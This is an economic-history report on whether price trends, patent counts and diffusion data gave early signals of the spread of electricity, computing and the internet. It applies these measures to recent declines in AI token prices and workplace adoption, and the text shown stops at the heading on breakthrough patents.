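# Which Signals Led the Spread of Electricity, Computing and the Internet

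## The three transitions, and what it means for a signal to lead

Electric power, the digital computer and the internet each took decades to move from invention to wide use. Forty years after Thomas Edison produced a practical electric lamp in 1879, American factories drew only slightly more than half of their power from electric motors. Economists call the spread of a technology among its potential users diffusion, and they measure it as a share of firms, workers, households or capital.

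During these transitions, prices also fell, the patent office granted more patents, and investors put money into new companies. Some of these changes look like early signals in hindsight, but it is less clear whether anyone could have used them that way at the time. This question has more practical importance now because researchers and statistical agencies collect similar data on artificial intelligence (AI), partly hoping for early notice of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

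### General-purpose technologies

Economists class electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual definition in a 1995 paper, which lists three traits. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling. It also makes other inventions possible. The electric motor, for example, saved fuel and also let engineers design factories differently.

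This last trait explains why economists expect such technologies to affect growth for a long time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with one-off inventions such as the light bulb. A one-off invention raises productivity growth while people are adopting it. Once the market is full, output per hour stays at its higher level, but the extra growth stops. A general-purpose technology prompts further inventions, so the extra growth can last much longer.

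In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compare electricity and information technology in the United States. They point out that most technologies have all three traits to some degree. They judge that electricity spread more widely, while information technology improved faster and led to more invention.

Critics object that the category of general purpose technologies is loose and its list of members subjective. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* reports that only steam, electricity and information technology appear on all eleven lists surveyed by the economic historian Alexander Field. The list in the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright were already worried in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*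 (1999) that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that technologies do lie on a continuum, but that it is still useful to name the extreme end, much as economists contrast capital-intensive with labour-intensive industries although many fall in between. There is little doubt that electricity and computing qualify as general purpose technologies. A more serious problem for the study of signals is how many separate cases to count. Field's survey treats semiconductors, computers and the internet as one entry, whereas the National Science Board lists semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as three.

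### Chronology

The dates that follow are American unless another country is named.

The Pearl Street station in New York, the world's first large central power station, began supplying electricity in 1882, three years after Edison's lamp. Hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls followed in the mid-1890s. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the plant to 1894, while Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the opening of the transmission line in 1896. Alternating current made it possible to send this power cheaply over longer distances. Even so, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the line opened.

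Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the electrification of factories as very rapid between 1899 and 1919 and considerably slower after that, with a plateau at about 1929. By then nearly 70 percent of households also had electric service. Electricity went from a marginal source of factory power to the main one between 1899 and 1919, but the totals for manufacturing show no obvious slowdown in 1919. David and Wright put the electric share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, a gain of almost three percentage points a year, which is no slower than in the fifteen years before 1919.

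The economic gains from electricity came late. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital, was less than 1 percent a year in US manufacturing for some three decades, then rose to more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Paul David attributes much of the delay to the time firms needed to replace old but usable factories with ones laid out for electric motors.

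Computing followed an even longer path. Mainframes, the large central machines of the early industry, were already well known in 1952, when one correctly predicted the winner of the presidential election. Intel introduced the 4004 microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, in 1971. The first mass-market personal computers (the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80) went on sale in 1977, and the IBM PC set the standard from 1981. According to census surveys that Esposito and Zhang cite, 25 percent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 56 percent in 2003. The pickup in the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is usually dated to the mid-1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau, whose data end in 2003, date the improvement to about 1997.

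The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. ARPANET linked its first computers in 1969, and the internet opened to commercial use in 1995. In 1997, 16 percent of employed people used the internet at work, and by 2001, 42 percent did. About two-fifths of households had access five years after the commercial opening.

Economists have no good way to separate the internet's effect on productivity from that of computing. The commercial internet opened at about the time productivity growth rose, and people reached it through computers, many of which they already owned. Jovanovic and Rousseau treat the two as one technology, "IT". The three transitions therefore amount to fewer than three independent cases, and arguably fewer than two, since computers depend on electricity.

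Having only three transitions limits what any pattern can prove. A series that has nothing to do with technology and rises in half of all decades would, by chance, rise ahead of three independent transitions one time in eight. With two transitions, it would do so one time in four.

Some evidence comes from other countries, but it is disputed. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War, and read this as a milder version of the American surge. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity gain from electrification.

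David and Wright also disagree with Ristuccia and Solomou about how far Britain had caught up by the end of the 1930s. In David and Wright's account, electric power had spread about as far through British manufacturing as through American. Ristuccia and Solomou find that for much of the period an American factory worker used three times as much electricity as a European one. Both can be right, because a factory can switch entirely to electric motors and still use little power per worker. But an observer who tracked the spread of electric power would have announced the end of the British transition years before one who tracked electricity use per worker.

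### Dating the arrival of a technology

We need a starting date for a technology to tell whether a signal led or lagged it, but there are too many famous inventions to choose from. Electricity could begin with the lamp, with Pearl Street or with Niagara. Jovanovic and Rousseau avoid picking an invention by defining the arrival of a general-purpose technology as the point at which it reaches one percent diffusion in the median sector.

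For electricity, they calculated the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in each of 15 manufacturing sectors, then took the median. Because the figures come at roughly ten-year intervals, they drew a straight line through the 1890s and found that the median passed one percent in 1894. For information technology, they used the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors across the economy, for which annual data exist. The same threshold gave a date of 1971. Under their rule, an era ends when the diffusion curve flattens. This happened in about 1929 for electricity and had not yet happened for information technology when they wrote.

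The dates match Niagara and the microprocessor well, but the rule has weaknesses. It measures electricity by its share of the horsepower in a factory sector, and computing by its share of all capital in a sector that may be retail or legal services, so one percent means something different in each case. Jovanovic and Rousseau leave open whether one percent is the right threshold and value it mainly as a common standard. Bekar and colleagues call any such dates "somewhat arbitrary", because a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge with no single starting point. They think the computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but that any year in between is debatable.

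Esposito and Zhang instead divide each transition into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and count years from the first usable product. The dates under each method are below.

| Event | Electricity | Computing | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1879–82 | 1971 | 1969 |
| One percent in the median sector | 1894 | 1971 | counted with computing |
| First usable product | 1896 | 1977 | 1995 |
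| Rise in productivity growth | about 1919 | mid-1990s | not separable from computing |

The product clock is closer to what people at the time experienced, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as usable. Pearl Street had paying customers fourteen years before the Niagara line, and large organisations ran mainframes for two decades before the Apple II. The judgement matters a good deal for AI. Esposito and Zhang start the AI clock with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years later, 45 percent of employed adults in the United States used generative AI for their jobs, close to the internet's 42 percent six years after its first product.

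If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, AI took about three and a half years to reach the same 45 percent. Workplace use of the internet was between 16 and 26 percent after the same length of time. AI has therefore spread either about as fast as the internet or much faster, depending on which product counts as the first that ordinary workers could use. ChatGPT seems the more natural starting point for comparing use at work, since very few workers had any use for GPT-2.

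### Lead time

A signal leads if it moves before the change it is supposed to predict, which is called the target event. The three main candidates for the target event are the arrival of the technology, the fastest phase of its diffusion, and the rise in productivity growth. The lead time is the number of years from the signal's move to the target event, and it is negative if the signal lags.

Whether the fall in American share prices in 1973–74 led the arrival of computing depends on the date chosen for that arrival. Some economic models predict such a fall when a general-purpose technology arrives, because investors realise that it will make existing machines and firms less valuable. The fall came two to three years after computing arrived if the date is 1971, but three to four years before if computing arrived with the personal computers of 1977.

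The choice of target event can matter even more. Jovanovic and Rousseau find two surges in US patents per person, one between 1900 and 1930 and the other after 1977. Both began six years after the technology arrived, as dated by the one-percent rule. On the product clock, the electricity-era surge still lags by four years, and the later one coincides with the first personal computers. But both surges began nearly two decades before the rise in productivity growth, so whether patents are a leading indicator depends on the event they are meant to lead.

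Three tests help separate a useful signal from a coincidence. The signal should have moved before the target event, been observable at the time, and stayed flat when no transition came.

The test of timing is fair only if the analyst decides beforehand which event to target and how to measure time. Each technology in the table has several possible reference dates, and an analyst who chooses among them afterwards can make many series appear to lead.

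A stricter requirement is that people could read the signal at the time. The usable lead is the lead time left after subtracting the delay before the data were published and could be told apart from noise. Share prices in 1973–74 had no publication delay, but oil prices soared and a recession began in the same years, so investors had no obvious reason to blame the microprocessor for their losses. Jovanovic and Rousseau also find no comparable fall in the early 1890s, so experience with electricity would not have helped investors recognise the signal. Even with the dating that favours it, the signal had little or no usable lead.

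Diffusion data, by contrast, bear directly on the technology but arrive late. No one in 1894 could have known that the median manufacturing sector had just passed one percent, because the date depends on figures from the end of the decade. The 1971 date for computing comes from capital tables issued in 2002. Historians often work with revised series, but testing whether a signal was readable at the time requires the data vintage, meaning the series as it stood on the date in question.

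More fundamentally, early signals are hard to read because inventors cannot know beforehand everything that economists see in hindsight, a distinction Bresnahan (2010) draws in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*. A firm usually understands its own technology but knows much less about other industries that might one day use it, and those industries know little about what has become technically possible. Once a product is on sale, each side can observe the other and look for new uses. If this is right, signals from before the first commercial product are weak evidence of how general a technology will become, however early they move. Bekar and colleagues note exceptions in both directions, with observers recognising the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on but being surprised by the wide reach of computers and the internet.

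### False alarms and the choice of cases

A signal is a false alarm if it moves but no transition follows. Historians study electricity, computing and the internet because they succeeded, so we cannot use these three cases to learn how common false alarms are.

Suppose that prices fall steeply for ten young technologies, and three of them go on to transform the economy. A historian who examines only those three will find that falling prices preceded every transition. An observer who had relied on the same signal to predict a transition in all ten cases would have been wrong seven times. Someone watching a new technology needs to know how often a price fall leads to a transition, which can only be estimated from a sample that includes the failures. Hydrogen fuel cells belong in such a sample. Bekar and colleagues credit them with many of the characteristics of a potential general-purpose technology,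 but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread widely.

Some definitions make this bias worse. The published version of Jovanovic and Rousseau's chapter describes a general-purpose technology as "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact", which excludes any technology without a large effect on the economy from the sample. Bekar and colleagues reject this definition for a related reason. They define a general-purpose technology by its characteristics alone and leave its economic effects an open question.

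The choice of country can introduce the same bias. Most of the evidence on signals comes from the United States, which has the fullest data but also led in electrification and had the most dramatic productivity surge. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right that other countries electrified without a comparable gain, a signal that correctly predicted the American surge would have been misleading elsewhere.

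A technology can also reach one target event without reaching another. Lasers meet all the criteria that Bekar and colleagues set for a general-purpose technology, and industries from retail to medicine use them. But they caused no visible disruption in the wider economy, apparently because they fitted into existing ways of working. An early signal about lasers would have been right about diffusion but a false alarm about faster productivity growth.

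## Prices and technical performance

New technologies usually get cheaper for years before most people use them, and sellers publish prices long before anyone counts the users. Price is therefore an obvious candidate for an early signal, but it is hard to interpret because quality changes at the same time.

### Holding quality constant

If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, the price of computation has halved. A quality-adjusted price reflects this drop because it is the price of a fixed amount of performance, such as one unit of computation, rather than the price of one machine. Statisticians calculate quality-adjusted prices in two main ways.

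A matched-model index follows each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. It works well when sellers mark down old products as better ones arrive. If sellers keep the old products' prices unchanged and offer improvements only in new products, the index hardly moves, because a new product enters the comparison only in its second month on sale.

A hedonic index uses a regression of price on measured characteristics, such as speed and memory, to estimate how much the price of a product with unchanged characteristics fell between two dates. The economist Gregory Chow applied this method to computers from 1955 to 1965, using multiplication time, memory size and access time as the characteristics, as Nordhaus (2007) recounts in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*.

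Estimates of growth in computer performance per dollar depend on how one measures performance. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks using 30 personal computers tested over eleven months in 1998–99. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96, but performance per dollar rose by 46 percent a year on one benchmark and 27 percent on the other.

The price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't capture all of the fall in the cost of electric power. A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 1930 as in 1903, but factory owners used electricity to turn shafts, and better motors got more work out of each kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity falls by 10 percent and a new motor needs 20 percent less electricity for the same job, the cost of powering that job falls by 28 percent. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) finds that motors themselves also became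 much cheaper, but notes that economists have no hedonic (quality-adjusted) price index for them. Comparisons with computing therefore understate how much electric power improved.

### The historical series

Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that, relative to consumer prices in general, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 between 1903 and 2000, and the price of motor vehicles fell by about the same factor between 1901 and 2000. Computer prices fell by a factor of about 10,000 between 1960 and 1999. The average decline was 2.3 percent a year for electricity and vehicles and 21 percent a year for computers.

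The electricity series begins nine years after the technology's arrival date of 1894, so it cannot show whether prices fell first. It also has only four actual readings between 1903 and 1922.

Jovanovic and Rousseau report that electricity prices fell at about the same pace as equipment prices in general until 1960, which would mean that the fall in electricity prices did not stand out at the time. However, they had no quality-adjusted equipment prices from before 1947 and used the price of electricity instead for 1902–46, so the two series match by construction for most of the period.

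The cost data in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) are better evidence that electricity did not stand out. Of the paper's 53 technologies with falling costs, more than 40 became cheaper faster than electricity did, including polyester fibre, ammonia and Japanese beer. Most of these series are much shorter than the one for electricity, so the comparison is rough. Still, an observer would have learned very little from a fall of 2 percent a year.

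Computing stood out for how far its cost fell. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand calculation in 1850 and the machines of 2006. Computing with the machines of 1900–39 still cost about a fifth as much as using a clerk. Costs began to fall much faster in about 1944, by 31 percent a year until 1980 and by 47 percent a year after that.

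The break came 27 years before computing reached one percent of capital in the median sector, and about half a century before productivity growth picked up. A lead that long is of little use for predicting when either would happen. Changes in the pace of the fall were also hard to interpret. In Nordhaus's regression, the decline slowed to 19 percent a year in the decade after 1975, just as personal computers went on sale, so an observer might have concluded that progress in computing was coming to an end.

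The decline in computing prices sped up to 52 percent a year in the decade after 1985, about ten years before productivity growth rose. This is the best evidence for computing prices as a leading indicator. But they did not signal the slowdown in productivity growth that began in many countries in the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) finds that the cost of computation kept falling at its earlier pace until the mid-2010s.

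Nordhaus's index leaves out data transmission, which matters most for the internet. The cost of laser diodes, which send signals through optical fibre, fell by about 30 percent a year over the 13 years in Farmer and Lafond's data. This is only a rough guide to the price of carrying data, which also depends on cables, switching equipment and competition among carriers.

| What the series prices | Period | Fall per year | Years to fall tenfold |
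|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (Jovanovic and Rousseau) | 1903–2000 | 2.3% | 97 |
| Motor vehicles (Jovanovic and Rousseau) | 1901–2000 | 2.3% | 99 |
| Computers (Jovanovic and Rousseau) | 1960–1999 | 21% | 10 |
| Computation (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 31% | 6 |
| Computation (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 47% | 4 |
| Laser diodes (Farmer and Lafond) | 13 years | 30% | 6 |

Between the typical machine of the 1960s and that of the 1990s, the cost of computation in Nordhaus's series fell by a factor of 1.6 million, compared with 10,000 in Jovanovic and Rousseau's series. Both declines are exceptional, but estimates of when computing became cheap enough for a particular use would differ greatly depending on the series used.

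### From price to adoption

The simplest explanation of why technology spreads as it gets cheaper is that a use becomes worthwhile once the price falls below its value to the user. People with the most valuable uses buy first, and each further price cut brings in more buyers.

Suppose a technology costs $100 today and its price falls by 30 percent a year. A price falling at that rate drops tenfold in about 6.5 years, so a use worth $10 becomes worthwhile after 6.5 years and a use worth $1 after 13. In general, if the price is P, the use is worth V and the price falls by a fraction r each year, the wait in years is:

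ln(P / V) ÷ −ln(1 − r)

An analyst can estimate P and r from a price series but usually does not know V. If V could be anywhere between $1 and $10, adoption could come at any time between 6.5 and 13 years from now, even if the price trend is steady. For a price that falls as slowly as electricity's did, the same range of V gives possible adoption dates that span almost a century.

A smooth price trend can also produce a sudden jump in adoption. If most uses are worth just under $5, very few people buy for more than eight years, and then many buy at once. The price series alone would not show in advance when that jump would come.

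The value of using a technology can also change. Jovanovic and Rousseau argue that the benefits of electricity outweighed its costs for most households only after 1915, when inventors began to produce electrical appliances. The price of a technology is only part of the cost of adopting it. If computers make up a fifth of the cost of computerising an office, halving their price cuts the total by only a tenth.

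Fast price falls can delay adoption. A firm that puts off buying a $1,000 computer for a year saves $300 if the price is falling by 30 percent a year. Leaving aside interest and wear, it should buy now only if a year's use is worth more than $300. If the price were falling by 2 percent a year, a year's use would have to be worth more than only $20. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest such waiting as a possible reason why computers spread more slowly than electric power. They find it puzzling that households took up personal computers no faster than electricity, even though computer prices fell much faster.

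The incentive to wait is weaker for services that customers pay for as they use them, such as electricity or access to an AI model. A customer who starts today still gets next year's lower price. Waiting saves money only on setup costs, such as wiring a building or fitting software around a particular model.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Even the price half of this calculation requires a forecast. Two formulas are in common use. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

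cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, relates cost to experience:

cost = B × x^(−w)

In this case x is the total number of units ever produced. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is about 20 percent if w is 0.32.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula only to the data before some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later, a method called hindcasting, which gave them 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The typical error from their fitted model is a factor of about 1.5 for forecasts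 ten years ahead and about 3 for forecasts twenty years ahead.

If a price falls by 30 percent a year, an error of a factor of 3 in the price shifts the date it reaches a given level by about three years. This is less than the 6.5 years of uncertainty that came from not knowing the value of the use. If these typical errors apply, the main obstacle to predicting when people will adopt a fast-improving technology is uncertainty about what they will use it for.

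Moore's law and Wright's law perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production x grows at rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt), replacing time with production in Moore's law gives Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially for almost every technology. The later study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

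However, a falling price means different things under the two laws. If costs fall simply with time, a price fall can come before adoption and help cause it. If costs fall because producers learn by making more, price and adoption drive each other, and a falling price is partly a sign that adoption is already under way. The historical data do not settle which law is right.

Farmer and Lafond recast Moore's law as a random walk. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and past shocks never wash out. They made 8,212 hindcasts, each based on just five yearly changes, and found that the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to:

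τ + τ²/m

In this formula, τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes, forecast errors are typically about three times as large twenty years ahead as five years ahead. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. There is some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond about eleven years.

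The method gives probabilities rather than dates. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year for three decades, yet Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent. They use the same method to calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year. This amounts to a threshold account of adoption, with the rival's price as the threshold. But it requires a cost series for the rival, and nobody publishes one for an established way of running an office.

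These tests probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose even as experts kept forecasting them too low. To decide which to drop, they needed the full series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

### The price of AI

AI developers charge per million tokens, which are fragments of text that a model reads or writes. The best-known estimates of price declines take a fixed benchmark score and track the cheapest model that reaches it. Measuring this way, the research group Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance on six benchmarks, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data come from between April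 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The steepest falls came towards the end of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Even a fivefold fall is 80 percent a year, much faster than anything in the table above. But these figures describe the cheapest model that passes a test, and most buyers use other models. Hedonic indices cover the whole market and give slower rates. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. It finds that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 percent interval: 10 to 59 percent). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang,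 Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a fall of about 70 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Some of the gap may come from the dates, since the second paper's data include most of 2024.

Both studies find that the decline came through new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. Zhu's matched-model index fell by only 7 percent a year. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models with no hedonic adjustment to price software in the consumer price index, so official statistics built this way would miss most of the decline.

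A decline of 40 percent a year lies between Nordhaus's two rates for computation, and one of 70 percent exceeds both. Such steep declines are rare. In Farmer and Lafond's data, only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing became cheaper by 30 percent a year or more, and nothing else exceeded about 12 percent. The first four were parts of computing and the internet. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, but the technology has so far mattered mainly within biology and medicine. The rate for AI is therefore a more informative signal than electricity's 2 percent was, although four of these five precedents come from the same transition.

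Some widely quoted figures exaggerate the fall in AI prices or conflate different things. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This compares the top model of 2020 with a budget model from 2025. Prices in the paper's dataset range from $0.01 to $150, so choosing different models can produce almost any rate of decline. The comparison is still informative because Gemini 2.0 Flash outperforms the much more expensive GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

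The price of a token also differs from the price of a completed task. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a task can take many more tokens than before. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most advanced models is rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, but this result is weak because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few models to test it.

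The benchmarks may be unreliable, because a model's score rises without any gain in ability if test questions leak into its training data. Zhu found signs of this in six of nine benchmarks. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of three statistical treatments it roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the price decline. As with the personal computers of 1998–99, different tests can rank products the same way but give different rates of improvement. Across all of Zhu's treatments, with and without the suspect benchmarks, the price per token falls by 29 to 59 percent a year.

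The decline has also been uneven. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when several strong new models went on sale, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Half a year without a decline is too short to show that the trend has ended, but the trend is estimated from very little data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated trend contributes more to forecast error than the accumulated shocks do once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. For Zhu's index, that happens after only a year and a half.

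## Patents and research papers

Inventors often patent an idea years before anyone sells a product based on it, and researchers may publish it even earlier. Patents and papers could therefore be early signs of a new technology, before it has a price to track.

### What a patent count measures

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a public description of how it works. Patents are easy to count, and the American series goes back to 1790. But a patent count leaves out inventions that nobody patented, and it counts a trivial improvement the same as the telephone.

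Researchers try to correct for this with citations. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, and a patent examiner has the final say over the list. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) reports that almost half of US patents receive one citation or none, while fewer than one in a thousand receive more than 100. Citations are a noisy guide to importance, though. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) mentions a patent for a method of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old in 2002. By 2018 it had 11 citations, several of them from patents on DNA.

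Citations also arrive slowly. Slightly more than half come within six years of the cited patent's filing, and some come much later. A computer architecture patent that Siemens took out in 1976 had almost no citations until it expired in 1994, and then received more than 200. Patent counts are delayed too, because examination takes time. Hall and Trajtenberg's records of patents granted up to 2002 covered applications only up to about 1999. An analyst may therefore wait about three years to count the patents filed in a given year, and a decade or more to learn which of them mattered.

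### The two surges in US patents

Jovanovic and Rousseau found two surges in US patents per person, one from 1900 to 1930 and one after 1977. The first began after electricity had arrived and the second after computing had, but both began well before productivity growth rose. Raw patent counts therefore rose while these technologies were spreading, not before they arrived.

Even the first surge is disputed. Kelly and colleagues describe patents per person as "essentially flat" between 1870 and 1930. Both descriptions rest on official counts, so the disagreement is probably about how large a rise must be to count as a surge. If economists can't agree a century later that patenting surged, people at the time had little chance of recognizing it as a signal.

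The second surge is much clearer. NBER's research summary *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998) reports that US inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 applications a year from 1900 to 1980, and that applications peaked at about 120,000 a year in the following 15 years. But patent law changed at about the same time. In 1982 Congress set up a new appeals court for patent cases, which many people saw as friendly to patent holders. If patents became more valuable, firms would have applied for more of them even without inventing more.

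Kortum and Lerner tested this "friendly court" explanation in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* and rejected it. If a friendlier court had caused the increase, foreign inventors should have sought disproportionately more patents in the United States, but they did not. American inventors sought more patents both at home and abroad, where the new court had no power. A friendlier court should also have helped large firms with established patent departments the most, but small firms and newcomers increased their share of patents.

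This is good evidence that the court was not the main cause of the surge, but it doesn't make the surge a signal of computing's spread. Patenting rose evenly across industries rather than mainly in fields such as software or biotechnology. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite Kortum and Lerner as showing that technology caused the surge, but Kortum and Lerner credit changes in how firms managed research, especially a shift towards applied work. Computers helped by speeding up research, but a patent count alone could not have shown that.

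Other economists give the law a larger role. Gallini (2002) reviews work linking the reforms to the rise in patenting, including a study of semiconductors by Hall and Ziedonis. Hall and Trajtenberg explain that some large semiconductor firms built up patents after the mid-1980s to fend off lawsuits and to bargain over licences. Cook (2007), in *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation*, finds that friendlier courts and more productive research both contributed to the growth in patent lawsuits. The dates fit a mixed explanation. The surge that Jovanovic and Rousseau describe began five years before the court existed, so the court cannot have started it, but the steepest rise came afterwards.

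Trademarks offer a partial check because they don't depend on patent law. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that trademarks per person followed a similar pattern to patents, with a steeper upward trend. This supports the view that something besides the law was changing. But firms can register new brands for nearly identical products, so a rise in trademarks may reflect fiercer competition rather than more invention.

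### Searching patents for a general-purpose technology

Since total counts say little about which technology is behind a rise, some researchers have looked for the marks of a general-purpose technology in individual patents. Hall and Trajtenberg start from the idea that inventors in many different fields should cite such a technology. Their measure of generality is:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

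Here s₁ is the share of a patent's citations that come from the first technology class, s₂ the share from the second, and so on. A patent scores 0 if all its citations come from one class and 0.9 if they come evenly from ten.

Patents with few citations get generality scores that are too low, because two citations can come from at most two classes. Multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, removes this bias on average. If a patent has two citations from different classes, the correction raises its score from 0.5 to 1, so the measure is very unreliable when N is small. Without the correction, average generality appeared to fall for patents filed after about 1993, but only because inventors had not yet had time to cite these newer patents.

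Hall and Trajtenberg applied the measure to the 780 most cited of nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. Most of the highest-scoring patents were in chemicals. This is partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes, so citations from within chemistry look like citations from many fields. But an international classification gave a similar result.

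They then kept only patents that ranked in the top fifth on three criteria: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their class over the next five years. Of the 20 patents left, 18 concerned information and communication technology, mainly software and internet commerce. The other two covered surgical stitches and a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment.

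Hall and Trajtenberg call the exercise a "qualified success", which seems fair as a description of the past, but it is much weaker as a way of getting early notice. One of the 20 patents dates from 1983, twelve years before the internet opened to commerce, and its owner later asserted it against Microsoft and Apple. But the inventor was probably not thinking of internet commerce, and the patent stands out only because of what others patented later.

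Electricity is a harder test because its patents are older. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, used citations to patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. Electrical patents grew fastest, but the citations to them did not come from an especially wide range of fields. Moser and Nicholas rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

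Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, applied three tests to US patents of all kinds from the mid-nineteenth century to 1930 and reached the opposite conclusion. The first test measured growth, and electrical patents rose from about 1 percent of all patents in 1850 to almost 10 percent in 1930. The second searched the text of non-electrical patents for electrical terms. The share of non-electrical classes containing such terms rose from under 5 percent in 1850 to over 80 percent by 1930. The third counted how many non-electrical classes shared a patent with electrical ones. By the early 1920s, electrical technology combined with more classes outside its own field than mechanical or chemical technology did.

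The two studies use different samples, but the use of citations probably matters more. The patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so most recorded citations of a 1920s patent come from inventions made decades later. Bell's 1876 telephone patent has no recorded citation before 1956. An inventor can also use electricity without citing an electrical patent. Petralia gives the example of a 1960 tape recorder. Its patent description is full of electrical terms, but the patent cites only communications and mechanical patents.

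Sutthiphisal's *Knowledge Diffusion and Crossover Inventions* offers a possible reason. It found that technical training mattered more than knowledge passing between industries for electrical inventions made outside the electrical industry between 1890 and 1910. Engineers who had learned about electricity in college would have left few traces in citations.

Petralia's case is stronger for electricity, but the vocabulary test is easy to pass because it has no comparison with, say, chemical terms, which may also have spread as patents grew longer and more numerous. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argues that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity. It uses Swedish industrial data instead, and finds that electrification improved energy productivity in industries that used electricity for several purposes. Patent tests can also give a positive result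 for narrower technologies. Petralia notes that Feldman and Yoon found the traits of a general-purpose technology in a method for recombining genes, which has had far less effect on the economy than electricity.

Petralia's figures also contain a possible early signal. Electrical patents rose from 3.3 percent of all patents in 1880 to 6.5 percent in 1890, shortly before electricity's arrival date of 1894. The total count provided no such signal. But the electrical share then fell to 5.3 percent in 1900, just as factories were starting to adopt electric motors. An observer in 1890 also would not have had exactly these numbers, because the patent office reclassifies old patents whenever it creates or redefines a class.

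### Breakthrough patents

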